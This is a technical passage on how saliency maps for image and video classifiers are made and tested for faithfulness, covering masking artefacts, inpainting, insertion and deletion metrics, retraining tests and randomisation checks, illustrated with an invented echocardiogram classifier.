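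Their main experiment used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded how the network's predictions changed. For a partly blacked-out photograph of a flatworm, the network's answers included "jigsaw puzzle", "cliff dwelling" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares slightly resembles. It was wrong whether the researchers had removed the most important squares, the least important or a random selection. Blacking out a quarter of a picture was enough to make most of the new predictions largely unrelated to the original subject. When they removed half of every photograph at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

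This bias carries over into saliency maps. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that hides groups of pixels in many combinations and estimates from the model's scores how much each group matters. They mapped the same photographs using eight different colours for the hidden pixels, changing nothing else, and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random maps would.

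A classifier for aortic stenosis might treat a black patch as a sign of disease, because a calcified valve can cast a dark shadow on an ultrasound image. Black is therefore not necessarily a safer choice for echocardiograms, even though they already contain a lot of it.

Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the bias. One works for vision transformers, which process each patch of a picture as a separate item, called a token. Leaving out the tokens for the hidden region avoids the need for replacement content. With tokens missing, a small vision transformer either kept the answer "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug", and across the test set it usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the picture. With a video transformer, an analyst could in principle drop blocks of the clip in the same way, but the map could then be no finer than the blocks. A token is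 also either present or absent, which does not suit an optimiser that changes mask values in small steps.

The other remedy is to train the network on masked images. After training with half the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less often under masking. However, a map of the retrained network does not explain the original one, so this remedy helps a hospital only if the developers train the classifier this way before they deploy it.

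STEP and its predecessors mostly use blur, which avoids the hard edges of a black square. Jain and colleagues report that other kinds of replacement content led to similar conclusions, so a softer fill does not guarantee that the fill won't affect the map. Blur also preserves colours and the general layout. Trędowicz and colleagues were concerned that an optimiser could rely on this remaining information, so they fill the hidden area with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same picture. They also state that the kept region is sufficient only together with the replacement content, a limitation that applies to every preservation mask. For the invented stenosis clip, the score of 0.91 is therefore for the valve region plus a blurred version of everything else, not for the valve region alone.

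A mask that works with one kind of filling may fail with another. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of pixels from several methods' maps and filled the rest with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. For one vision transformer, the average probability of the target class was 74.2 percent with their own maps and 23.7 percent with maps from extremal perturbation. The two methods also rank pixels differently, so the change of filling may explain only part of this gap. An analyst can test a mask with each new kind of filling by running the classifier once, without repeating the optimisation.

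### Filling the gap with plausible tissue

Software can fill the hidden region with invented content that fits the surroundings, rather than blurring it. This is called inpainting. Chang and colleagues used a generative model for this in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2019). The edit is called "counterfactual" because it is meant to show what score the classifier would have given if that part of the image had been different.

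Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, developed a version for mammograms (breast X-rays). They objected that blur, noise and grey patches create tissue that could not exist and may look diseased. Their optimiser produces a deletion mask by searching for a small, smooth region that, when replaced with healthy tissue, lowers the classifier's score for a mass.

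A separate network generates the replacement tissue. It is trained only on healthy mammograms, in which software cuts up to 400 holes of 8 by 8 pixels, and learns to restore the missing pixels. Its filters use only the pixels that are still present and scale up their output to compensate for the missing ones. Once a filter produces a value at the edge of a hole, the next layer treats that position as present, so the hole fills from the edge inwards and the new tissue takes its texture from the surroundings.

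Major and colleagues checked whether the invented tissue disturbs the classifier, using a test set of 334 scans with masses and 778 healthy ones. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a mass scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy scan. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, repeated the check with test sets of the same size.

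| Tissue replaced | AUC, Major and colleagues | AUC, Lenis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Healthy tissue only | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Tissue in masses | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Replacing healthy tissue made almost no difference, a clear improvement on black squares. Lenis and colleagues found the same on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, where the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.88. They could not test replacing diseased tissue on these X-rays because nobody had outlined it.

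The result for masses is harder to interpret. If the classifier had relied entirely on the masses and the software had removed them completely, the AUC should have dropped close to 0.5, but it dropped only to 0.83 or 0.86. The researchers placed the holes at random, so parts of the masses may have remained. The inpainting may also have left traces of them, or the classifier may use signs outside the outlined area. We cannot tell from the AUC figures which explanation is right.

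Lenis and colleagues write that the replaced regions are healthy by definition, but this assumes that the inpainting network always produces healthy tissue. The network was trained only on healthy scans, so its input is unfamiliar when the tissue around the hole is diseased. In severe aortic stenosis, for example, the heart muscle near the valve is often thickened, and nobody can be sure what valve the network would generate next to it.

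Inpainting also assumes that the new content differs from the old only in the disease. In the invented hospital, most healthy clips come from the general ward, where staff zoom in less. An inpainting network trained on those clips would learn the ward's typical zoom and brightness as well as what healthy valves look like. If the score fell after the software replaced a diseased valve, the cause could be the missing disease or the change in zoom. The training clips also affect how the network fills a hole in the text label. A network trained only on ward clips would probably fill it with plain background, but one also trained on clips from the specialist room might complete the missing letters.

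Finally, the hole has to be small enough for the surroundings to determine what belongs there. Major and colleagues name this as an advantage of searching for a small deletion region. A preservation mask that keeps 2 percent of a clip would require the network to generate the other 98 percent, so inpainting is better suited to deletion than to preservation.

Both mammogram studies used still images. Inpainting each video frame separately could produce a valve that changes shape abruptly from frame to frame, which would be a new artefact. An inpainting network for echocardiograms would have to generate a healthy valve that opens and closes in time with the rest of the heart.

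### A valve and a label that are each enough

A simplified version of the stenosis classifier shows how a map can mislead even when masking causes no side effects. Suppose the score is 0.95 whenever the valve or the text label is visible and 0.05 when neither is. Each frame is 112 by 112 pixels. The valve fills a 22 by 22 pixel square, about 4 percent of the frame, and the label fills a strip 42 pixels wide and 3 pixels tall, about 1 percent.

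| Visible part of the clip | Share of pixels | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0.95 |
| Label only | 1% | 0.95 |
| Valve only | 4% | 0.95 |
| Everything except the label | 99% | 0.95 |
| Everything except the valve | 96% | 0.95 |
| Everything except both | 95% | 0.05 |

The classifier would diagnose a ward patient from the valve alone, but the smallest preservation mask that keeps the score shows only the label, which could wrongly suggest that the classifier ignores the valve. Deleting one region at a time can also mislead. The score stays at 0.95 without the label and at 0.95 without the valve, so each region looks irrelevant. The score falls only when both are deleted, and a deletion search that works properly would find this combined region of 5 percent.

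Smoothing can change which region the map highlights. As a rough model of a smoothing kernel, suppose that the mask must consist of 14 by 14 pixel squares, which may overlap but must stay inside the frame. The valve is larger than one square in both dimensions, so overlapping squares can cover it exactly, using 22 × 22 = 484 pixels. The label is only 3 pixels tall, but any square that covers part of it is 14 pixels tall, so covering the whole label takes 42 × 14 = 588 pixels. The valve now requires 3.9 percent of the frame and the label 4.7 percent, so the smallest mask covers the valve instead of the label.

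For the same classifier, the map shows a shortcut with fine masks and anatomy with smooth masks. An analyst who adds smoothing to prevent adversarial masks may therefore also remove a real text label from the map. Smoothing is especially likely to affect burned-in text, rulers and small machine markings because they are thin.

The mask sizes tested also affect which regions are highlighted. Li and colleagues start at a preservation ratio of 5 percent. Without smoothing, a mask of that size can cover the label plus some background, the valve plus some background, or both regions. All of these masks score 0.95, so which one is shown depends on the smoothness terms and the optimiser's path, not on the class score.

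The same thing happens in real pictures. Trędowicz and colleagues show fourteen ImageNet photographs that contain several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. Their preservation masks tend to cover one or a few of the objects and leave out the rest. The researchers regard this as correct, since one strawberry is enough for the network to recognise strawberries. That is fair for a method designed to find a sufficient region, but it means that an uncovered region in a preservation map is no evidence that the classifier ignores it.

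An analyst can look for other sufficient regions by hiding each region found and searching again. Suppose the first search returns the label and the second, with the label hidden, returns the valve. If no mask reaches the threshold with both hidden, the list of regions is complete for this clip. Each search needs a full optimisation, and a real classifier may have many overlapping sufficient regions, so the analyst may have to stop before the list is complete.

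### Differences between runs and settings

If several masks score almost equally well, small differences in the procedure can determine which one is selected. To measure this effect in their own method, Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the optimisation with five random seeds for each photograph on each of two models, a small vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. Every search starts from the same uniform mask, and the seed determines the random distortions, blurs and crops used during the search.

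Intersection over union is the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover. When the optimiser preserved the class probability, the average between masks was 0.62 for the transformer and 0.60 for the convolutional network. For two masks of equal size, a value of 0.6 means they share about three quarters of their area. The general location was fairly stable, but about a quarter of each mask depended on chance.

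Masks from the two networks had an average overlap of only 0.13. Two masks of equal size with that overlap would share less than a quarter of their area. Since masks differed much less between seeds, Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks draw on different evidence. But both networks may be able to use many of the same regions, with the optimiser settling on different ones for each. The low overlap fits either explanation, because a preservation mask does not show every region that would be enough to preserve a network's output.

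These measurements come from everyday photographs. Trędowicz and colleagues also applied the method to retinal photographs of premature babies, but the agreement figures do not cover those images. Video adds a time dimension, which gives the optimiser many more masks to choose from, so agreement may be lower for video than for photographs.

Several settings have measurable effects:

- **The preserved output.** Trędowicz and colleagues can preserve either the class probability or the network's internal summary of the whole picture. On ten photographs, the transformer's masks had an average budget of 1.7 percent of the picture for the class probability and 8.6 percent for the summary.
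- **The number of steps.** Longer optimisation made their masks sparser. When they kept the top 10 percent of pixels, the average class probability was lower after 500 steps than after 50, at 73.1 against 79.6 percent.
- **The smoothness and size penalties.** Major and colleagues found their masks especially sensitive to the weight on smoothness. With both penalties switched off, the maps became scattered, and the average distance between the highlighted areas and the centres of the masses rose from 137 to 163 pixels.
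- **The ellipsoid length in STEP.** Li and colleagues tested several lengths by revealing pixels in the order of the map and averaging the class score. For everyday actions and a 3D convolutional network, the average was 0.761 without the ellipsoid term, 0.805 with a length of 8 frames and 0.784 with 14.

The STEP figures show that the ellipsoid length affects the quality of a map, but they don't show how far the highlighted region moves when the length changes. A study of medical video could measure this by computing maps of the same clips with several seeds and ellipsoid lengths and reporting how much the maps overlap. A valve that is highlighted under every setting is better evidence than one that is highlighted under only one.

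### Sufficient patterns that mean nothing to a person

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, asked how little of a picture a network needs to classify it and whether a person could recognise anything in what remains. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as ship, bird and aeroplane.

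Carter and colleagues' algorithm starts with the complete picture and removes pixels one at a time. At each step it removes the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, replacing it with the average value over all pictures. The pixels that remain longest form the subset. The algorithm has no smoothness penalty, so the subset can consist of scattered dots. Carter and colleagues kept the last 5 percent of the pixels, about 51 per picture, and gave them to three networks trained on complete pictures. As a control, they kept a random 5 percent. They also trained new networks only on the chosen subsets.

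| Network | Accuracy on complete pictures | On the chosen 5% | On a random 5% | After training on the chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The networks' accuracy hardly changed when 95 percent of each picture was missing, and their average confidence rose slightly. Four people who classified 100 similarly reduced pictures got 19.2 percent right on average, compared with about 94 percent for people who see complete pictures. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that have no recognisable content.

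They found a similar pattern on ImageNet images with a faster algorithm that removes many pixels at a time. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 percent of a picture to reach 90 percent confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they included sky.

Carter and colleagues attribute the problem to the networks and the data. Each subset does produce the high score, so the map correctly shows what is sufficient for it. They take the successful training on subsets as a sign that the dots carry real statistical patterns, which also hold in new pictures from the same collection. They warn that a method designed to produce sensible-looking maps could hide the networks' use of these patterns from users.

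The training result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the algorithm used the original network's prediction to choose the pixels in every picture, including the test pictures. The positions of the chosen pixels may therefore reveal that prediction, and a new network could learn to infer it from them. This would also explain why the new networks were about as accurate as the originals. The control with random pixels cannot rule this out, because random positions carry no information about the class.

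The search algorithm also affects which pixels are selected. For ResNet20, many subsets clustered along the bottom border of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how the algorithm breaks ties between equally unimportant pixels. Their faster algorithm selected different pixels, many near the edges. Subsets found using one network also rarely worked for another. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, classified them with 25.8 percent accuracy.

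The study reveals a fault in the models, because a reliable classifier should not assign near-certain confidence to 51 scattered dots that people cannot recognise. But the study does not establish that the networks rely on those dots when they receive the complete picture. They may use the shape of the ship when it is visible and still respond to the dots when nothing else is left. The map is wrong only if someone presents it as a full account of how the network normally classifies images.

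STEP would be unlikely to show that an echocardiogram classifier responds to scattered dots, because its seed mask is too coarse. Even if a STEP map highlights only the valve, the classifier might also respond to meaningless dots. An analyst could check by also running a search without smoothing, although this might produce an adversarial mask. No single level of smoothing avoids both the risk of missing scattered dots and the risk of producing an adversarial mask.

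Carter and colleagues tested two ways to make networks less prone to overinterpretation. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident prediction, as did hiding a random 20 percent of the pixels during both training and testing. For ResNet18, hiding pixels lowered accuracy from 95.2 to 94.2 percent on ordinary pictures but raised it from 75.1 to 80.4 percent on artificially corrupted ones.

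### Evidence that lies in movement

STEP's frame-by-frame blur removes fine detail but preserves the movement of anything large. If a shape moves 5 pixels to the right between two frames, its blurred version also moves 5 pixels to the right, since away from the edges of the frame

blur(shifted frame) = shifted blur(frame)

How much of a pattern remains visible depends on its size. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every L pixels by

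exp(−2π²σ²/L²)

A blur with σ = 10 pixels leaves less than 1 percent of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, but 73 percent in one that repeats every 80 pixels. A heart chamber about 40 pixels wide corresponds roughly to half a cycle of the 80-pixel pattern, so a viewer would still see it expand and contract in the blurred clip, and the classifier receives the same information.

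In a preservation search, the blurred background still shows coarse movement, so the mask does not need to reveal it. Suppose a classifier detects a weak heart from the small movement of the chamber walls. That movement is visible through the blur, so the mask can use its whole area to reveal other regions, and the map leaves out the walls even though the diagnosis depends on them. In a deletion test, blurring the walls might hardly lower the score, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that they do not matter.

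A comparison by Li and colleagues is consistent with STEP masks relying on movement that remains in the blurred background. They tested STEP and Grad-CAM on Something-Something-V2, a collection of everyday clips in which the class depends on how a hand moves an object and not on the scene. When they revealed pixels to the 3D convolutional network in the order of each map, STEP scored 0.39 and Grad-CAM scored 0.54. On ordinary action clips, STEP scored higher, with 0.80 against 0.74 for Grad-CAM. The test filled the hidden pixels with the average of the training data, which contains no movement from the clip, so a STEP mask that had relied on movement in the blurred background would do badly.

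Li and colleagues suggest instead that the network may depend on large regions that persist over time, which coarse methods such as Grad-CAM happen to highlight. Testing STEP with a replacement that removes movement would help distinguish the two explanations.

Freezing is one such replacement. The software shows a single frame repeatedly, so the anatomy stays sharp but nothing moves. Reordering keeps every frame and changes the sequence. Mänttäri and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Video Features*, used freezing and reordering to study which parts of a video matter to a network. The edits differ in what they leave for the classifier to use:

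| Edit | What remains | What it removes | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur each frame | Coarse shapes and their movement | Fine detail | Blurred tissue may look diseased |
| Freeze one frame | All the detail of that frame | Movement and the content of other frames | A sudden jump when the clip resumes |
| Reverse the frames | Every frame and the amount of movement | The original direction of movement | Movements that never occur in a patient |
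| Shuffle the frames | Every frame | The order of events | Jumps throughout the clip |

The analyst needs more than one of these edits to interpret a change in the score. Suppose freezing the stenosis clip on a frame with a closed valve lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.40. The classifier may rely on movement, or it may need only one frame in which the valve is open. Shuffling the frames helps distinguish these cases because it keeps the frames with an open valve. If the score stays at 0.95 after shuffling, the classifier probably uses the appearance of individual frames and not their order. If the score falls, order may matter, but the jumps that shuffling creates between frames may also have caused the drop.

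Reversing the clip avoids jumps between frames, since neighbouring frames stay next to each other. But a classifier that uses the amount of movement and ignores its direction would give the reversed clip the same score, so an unchanged score does not show that movement is irrelevant.

Freezing can also be limited to a region. In the formula for an edited clip, the replacement content r then becomes a copy of one chosen frame s, so that

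x′_t = m_t · x_t + (1 − m_t) · x_s

A mask that is 0 over the valve and 1 elsewhere freezes the valve while the rest of the heart keeps beating. If the score falls sharply, and freezing an equally large region elsewhere has little effect, the classifier probably depends on how the valve changes during the clip. The analyst should repeat the test with several choices of the frozen frame s, because a valve frozen open and a valve frozen shut give the classifier different evidence. The training data also contained no still valves in beating hearts, so in this test too the score can change because of the edit itself rather than the lost motion.

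## How is a map's faithfulness to the model measured?

Freezing a valve tests one hypothesis about one region. To compare whole maps, or the methods that make them, researchers need a score for faithfulness. They have no correct map to compare against, so they test for properties a faithful map should have. For example, altering the highest-ranked pixels should change the class score most, and the map should change when the network's weights are scrambled.

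### Insertion and deletion

The two most common metrics both sort the pixels of a clip from the highest map value to the lowest. Insertion starts with a clip made entirely of replacement content and restores the original pixels in that order. Deletion starts with the complete clip and replaces pixels in the same order. The software runs the classifier after each of L steps, and the metric is the average class score:

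(1/L) · (sum of f_c over the clips after steps 1 to L)

A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Suppose an analyst restores the invented stenosis clip in five equal steps, in the map's order, and the class score rises to 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94. The insertion score is their average, 0.86. In a random order, the class scores might be 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.94, which average 0.46.

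A high insertion score shows that the top of the map is enough to restore the diagnosis early, given that replacement content. It does not show that the map includes everything the model can use. In the simplified stenosis classifier, the valve (4 percent of the frame) and the text label (1 percent) are each enough for a score of 0.95, which falls to 0.05 when both are hidden. With steps of 5 percent, two different maps of this classifier score as follows:

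| Order of the pixels in the map | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Valve and label, then background | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Valve, then background, label last | 0.95 | 0.905 |

Insertion gives both maps the same score, although one of them ranks the shortcut last. Deletion gives them different scores, because the diagnosis doesn't change until the label is removed. A deletion score is therefore also useful to a team looking for shortcuts.

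### When random maps beat Grad-CAM

Deletion was a poor metric in practice. Li and colleagues (2021) tried both metrics on random maps and five established methods before they scored STEP. At each step they changed either patches of 7 by 7 pixels or superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels.

The deletion metric ranked random maps above Grad-CAM. In one example, Li and colleagues removed the 20 percent of pixels with the highest values in each map. The clip masked using the random map was easier for a person to recognise than the one masked using Grad-CAM, but its class score was lower. They concluded that scattered holes act as an adversarial input. Abnormal masked clips can therefore distort the test of a map as well as the map itself.

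Li and colleagues then devised a measure of a metric's reliability. It rests on two assumptions: a map made by a reasonable method should beat a random map, and a metric should rank the methods in a similar order on every clip. For clip p, let w_p be the share of methods that beat the random map. For clips p and q, let ρ_pq be the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The reliability is a weighted average over all pairs of clips:

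α = (sum of w_p · w_q · ρ_pq) / (sum of w_p · w_q)

For example, suppose all five methods beat the random map on two clips and rank in the same order on both. On a third clip only one method beats it, so the clip's weight is 0.2, and the ranking there has a correlation of −0.5 with each of the other two. The plain average of the three correlations is 0, but α is (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 1.4 = 0.57, because disagreement counts for less when it comes from a clip on which few methods beat the random map.

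The weights also cancel if they are the same for every clip. A metric that ranked random maps above four of the five methods on every clip could have the same α as one that always ranked them last. The measure therefore mainly captures agreement between clips and does little to enforce the first assumption.

Li and colleagues reported only insertion scores for STEP because deletion had a much lower α than insertion. That choice is defensible, but it omits deletion, the metric that can reveal a second sufficient region.

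A reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods, and notes that agreement between images is necessary for a metric to be valid but does not guarantee it. For example, a metric that always favoured the smoothest map would be very reliable without measuring faithfulness. The insertion metric may partly do this, since Li and colleagues observe that methods with continuous, smooth maps tend to score higher. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found the metrics of its time unreliable for the model it tested and advised developers to use several.

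A change that improves a map's deletion score can also worsen its insertion score. In *SWAG-V*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues averaged gradients within superpixels to explain classifiers of everyday actions. When they used more and smaller superpixels, the deletion scores improved and the insertion scores got worse. The network and the gradient method stayed the same, so the change came from how finely the map divided the clip. They chose 120 superpixels as a compromise between the two metrics.

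### STEP's scores on three video collections

Li and colleagues evaluated STEP on two networks: R(2+1)D, a 3D convolutional network that handles space and time in separate filters, and ResNet50-LSTM, a recurrent model. The videos came from three non-medical datasets. UCF101-24 supplied 910 validation videos of sports and other actions. EPIC-Object supplied 500 validation clips of kitchen videos, filmed from the cook's viewpoint and labelled by object. Something-Something-V2 supplied 1,000 validation videos with labels that describe hand movements.

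The table gives insertion scores with patches. It also gives results for the pointing game, which counts how often the map's highest point falls in or near a box that a person drew.

| Videos | Network | Accuracy | Random insertion | Grad-CAM insertion | STEP insertion | Grad-CAM pointing | STEP pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101-24 | R(2+1)D | 97% | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 48.3% | 56.1% |
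| UCF101-24 | ResNet50-LSTM | 89% | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 27.3% | 53.1% |
| EPIC-Object | R(2+1)D | 71% | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| EPIC-Object | ResNet50-LSTM | 66% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Something-Something-V2 | R(2+1)D | 66% | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.39 | no boxes | no boxes |
| Something-Something-V2 | ResNet50-LSTM | 42% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 | no boxes | no boxes |

STEP always beat random maps and had the best pointing score of all ten methods in each of the four comparisons. Its insertion score was clearly ahead only on UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D, and several methods were almost level on the recurrent network. The scores were computed for the blurred sum of four masks, not for the single mask that a published picture may show.

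Grad-CAM's lead over STEP on Something-Something-V2 with R(2+1)D is the largest gap between the two methods. STEP also trailed XRAI, which scores whole regions and reached 0.50, and Excitation Backprop, which like Grad-CAM takes its map from a layer inside the network and reached 0.45. Movement left visible in the blurred background may not fully explain Grad-CAM's lead, because it also led slightly with the same network on EPIC-Object, whose labels name objects. The recurrent network showed no reversal on Something-Something-V2, but all the methods scored between 0.20 and 0.25 on it, so the comparison could hardly have revealed one.

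This evaluation did not test any diagnostic tasks, so applying its results to medical video is an inference. Some echocardiogram diagnoses depend on movement, such as how far the heart wall contracts. If the reversal carries over to a classifier for these diagnoses, a STEP map could be less faithful than a Grad-CAM map even though it looks sharper and follows the anatomy from frame to frame. However, the Grad-CAM map for R(2+1)D has only two positions in time for 16 frames, so it could not show which part of the heartbeat matters. Before relying on either method, a team should compare them on its own clips, using replacement content that removes movement.

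### Scoring a mask with the edit that produced it

STEP searches for a small region that keeps the class score high when everything else is hidden. Insertion measures how high the class score is when only a small region is visible. The first fifth of the insertion curve covers the 5 to 20 percent range of areas for which the optimiser produced its masks. A gradient map has no such advantage. Part of STEP's lead on the action clips may therefore come from the similarity between its objective and the metric.

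The circularity is harmless if the claim is only that a region is sufficient with a particular replacement content. If a mask keeps 5 percent of a clip and the score stays at 0.91, that result establishes the claim without a further metric. Fong and colleagues argue that the meaning of a perturbation analysis is clear from the outset, whereas most other methods start without a definition of importance and need validation afterwards. The circularity becomes a problem when someone cites the insertion score as independent evidence that the model relies on the region in the unedited clip.

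The circularity is most direct in REVEX, where Gaya-Morey and colleagues blurred regions to make the maps and, for consistency, used the same kind of blur to score them. Grad-CAM, which they tested for comparison, does not use blur. Sharing the blur did not guarantee a good score, however, as the adaptation that blurs everything except one region had the lowest insertion score on all three networks.

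The simplest remedy is to optimise the mask with one kind of replacement content and score it with another. Li and colleagues did this in part, making the masks with blur and scoring them with the training average. Both steps still used the same operation, which was to reveal a small region and read off the class score.

Hartley and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' EP-3D on 18,362 clips of everyday actions from Kinetics-400, setting hidden pixels to zero. On R(2+1)D, EP-3D beat Grad-CAM on deletion, scoring 0.074 against 0.118. On insertion it did worse, scoring 0.266 against Grad-CAM's 0.447. It also scored below a map that ranked pixels only by their distance from the centre of the frame, which scored 0.304.

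EP-3D did poorly on insertion even though it shares an objective with that metric. One possible reason is that an optimised mask contains mostly ones and zeros, so thousands of pixels tie for the highest value. Insertion needs a strict order, and ordering the tied pixels arbitrarily could scatter the restored area. Li and colleagues avoided most ties by adding up four masks and blurring the sum. A mask's insertion score may therefore depend on how the analyst turns it into a ranking.

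Whether a test detects anything can even depend on the filling. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a classifier that labels breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The classifier processes each scan as a sequence of slices and combines them with a transformer, much as some video models combine frames. They computed deletion scores for 116 test scans with several kinds of filling. Attention masking, like the dropped tokens in Jain and colleagues' tests, needs no filling.

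| Map | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Lower scores are better. With black patches, all the maps scored about as well as random maps, and their scores were close to one third, the average for a three-class model that gives every scan the same answer. Black patches seem to have disrupted the prediction wherever they were placed. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored far better than random maps.

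Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filling. Their evidence for the gap between good and random maps is stronger than their evidence for the order of the two leading methods, whose confidence intervals overlap in every column. The classifier was only 57 percent accurate, and the study did not include optimised masks. Still, a team that used only black patches might have concluded that no map of this classifier was good.

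**Retraining.** The second remedy is to train a network on the edited inputs. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test example, train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy, which should fall quickly if the map is good. A variant, KAR, keeps only the top-ranked pixels, so a good map should keep accuracy high. Hooker and colleagues, who introduced the approach for images, found that several saliency methods did about as well as random rankings.

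Li and colleagues tested STEP with KAR but not ROAR. They retrained R(2+1)D on UCF101-24, keeping 5, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels. At 5 and 10 percent, accuracy was clearly higher with STEP than with any other method. From 30 percent upwards, STEP still led, but its lead over Grad-CAM was smaller.

A high KAR score shows that the kept pixels contain enough information for a network to learn the classes, but the original network may not use that information. In the invented hospital, a map that kept only the words "VALVE LAB" would score well in KAR even if the original classifier had ignored them. ROAR would give a poor score to a faithful map of the valve, because removing the valve from every clip would leave the words, and the new network could learn the classes from them.

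The shape of the mask can also reveal the answer, as in Carter and colleagues' retraining experiment. The risk is larger when the map depends on the class it is meant to explain. Poolpol and colleagues measured a related effect without retraining. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three diagnoses, the deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score of 0.512. They suspect that part of a class-specific method's advantage comes from access to information about the class rather than from a better explanation.

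Later work showed that filling removed pixels with a fixed value can also distort ROAR. ROAD, a newer test, is designed to keep the edited images closer to normal ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reviews cases in which ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank the same methods differently.

Researchers can also train a model on data to which they have added a decisive feature, such as a marker in one corner. This feature serves as ground truth. A faithful map should highlight it, so researchers can check the map without masking. They must still confirm that the model learned the planted feature, and success with a bright marker may not carry over to a subtle sign of disease.

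### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two much less demanding randomisation checks, which test whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, the analyst computes a map, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and computes the map again. In the second, the analyst trains a new network on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn any real connection between image and diagnosis, and compares its map with the original network's. A map that hardly changes in these checks cannot explain what the original network learned.

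Fong and colleagues note that some popular gradient-based methods produce the same map whichever class the analyst asks about, or even whatever the network's parameters are. *When Explanations Lie*, a MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial that uses a small chest X-ray classifier, explains how such a map can still look anatomical. X-rays have strong edges and repeated structures, so a method that mostly traces edges will outline the ribs and lungs even for an untrained network. The tutorial uses the same target class for the trained and untrained networks, so that a change in the map cannot come from explaining a different answer.

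Passing these checks shows at most that the map depends on the learned weights. A program that drew a new random map every time would pass, because no two of its maps would match. The checks are therefore useful for rejecting methods, but passing them is weak evidence that a method is faithful.

Li and colleagues' 2021 evaluation of STEP included neither check. Running one would take some care, because an optimiser always returns a smooth mask of the requested size, even for a network with random weights. A smooth mask is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything. The threshold would not help either, since an untrained network gives every class a similar low score. The analyst should fix the area at, say, 5 percent and compare the masks' positions.

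Even two searches on the same network differ, with an average intersection over union of about 0.6 in Trędowicz and colleagues' tests. For comparison, two unrelated masks that each keep a share a of the clip share about a² of it and together cover 2a − a², so their expected overlap is roughly

a / (2 − a)

Two randomly placed masks that each cover 5 percent of a clip would have an overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.026. Suppose two searches on the trained classifier produce masks that overlap by 0.6, while the trained and scrambled classifiers' masks overlap by 0.05. Training then clearly affects where the mask falls. If the trained and scrambled classifiers' masks also overlapped by 0.6, the position would probably come from the clip or the smoothing.

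### Why the pointing game measures plausibility

The pointing game uses a box drawn around the object or action named by the label. Li and colleagues counted a hit if the map's highest point lay inside the box or within 7 pixels of it.

That tolerance matters on a 112-by-112-pixel frame. A valve that fills a 22-by-22-pixel box takes up 3.9 percent of the frame. Adding a 7-pixel margin with rounded corners enlarges the target to about 10 percent, so a random point would hit it about two and a half times as often.

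A person draws the box without using the classifier, so the pointing game measures a map's agreement with that person. For basketball clips, Li and colleagues found that the most decisive 5 percent of the pixels could lie on the backboard rather than the player. They consider this reasonable because networks often exploit the scenery in a data set. But the box surrounds the player, so a map that faithfully highlights the backboard counts as a miss. Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe a similar case in cricket, where several methods highlighted the wicket, which was outside the box around the bowler.

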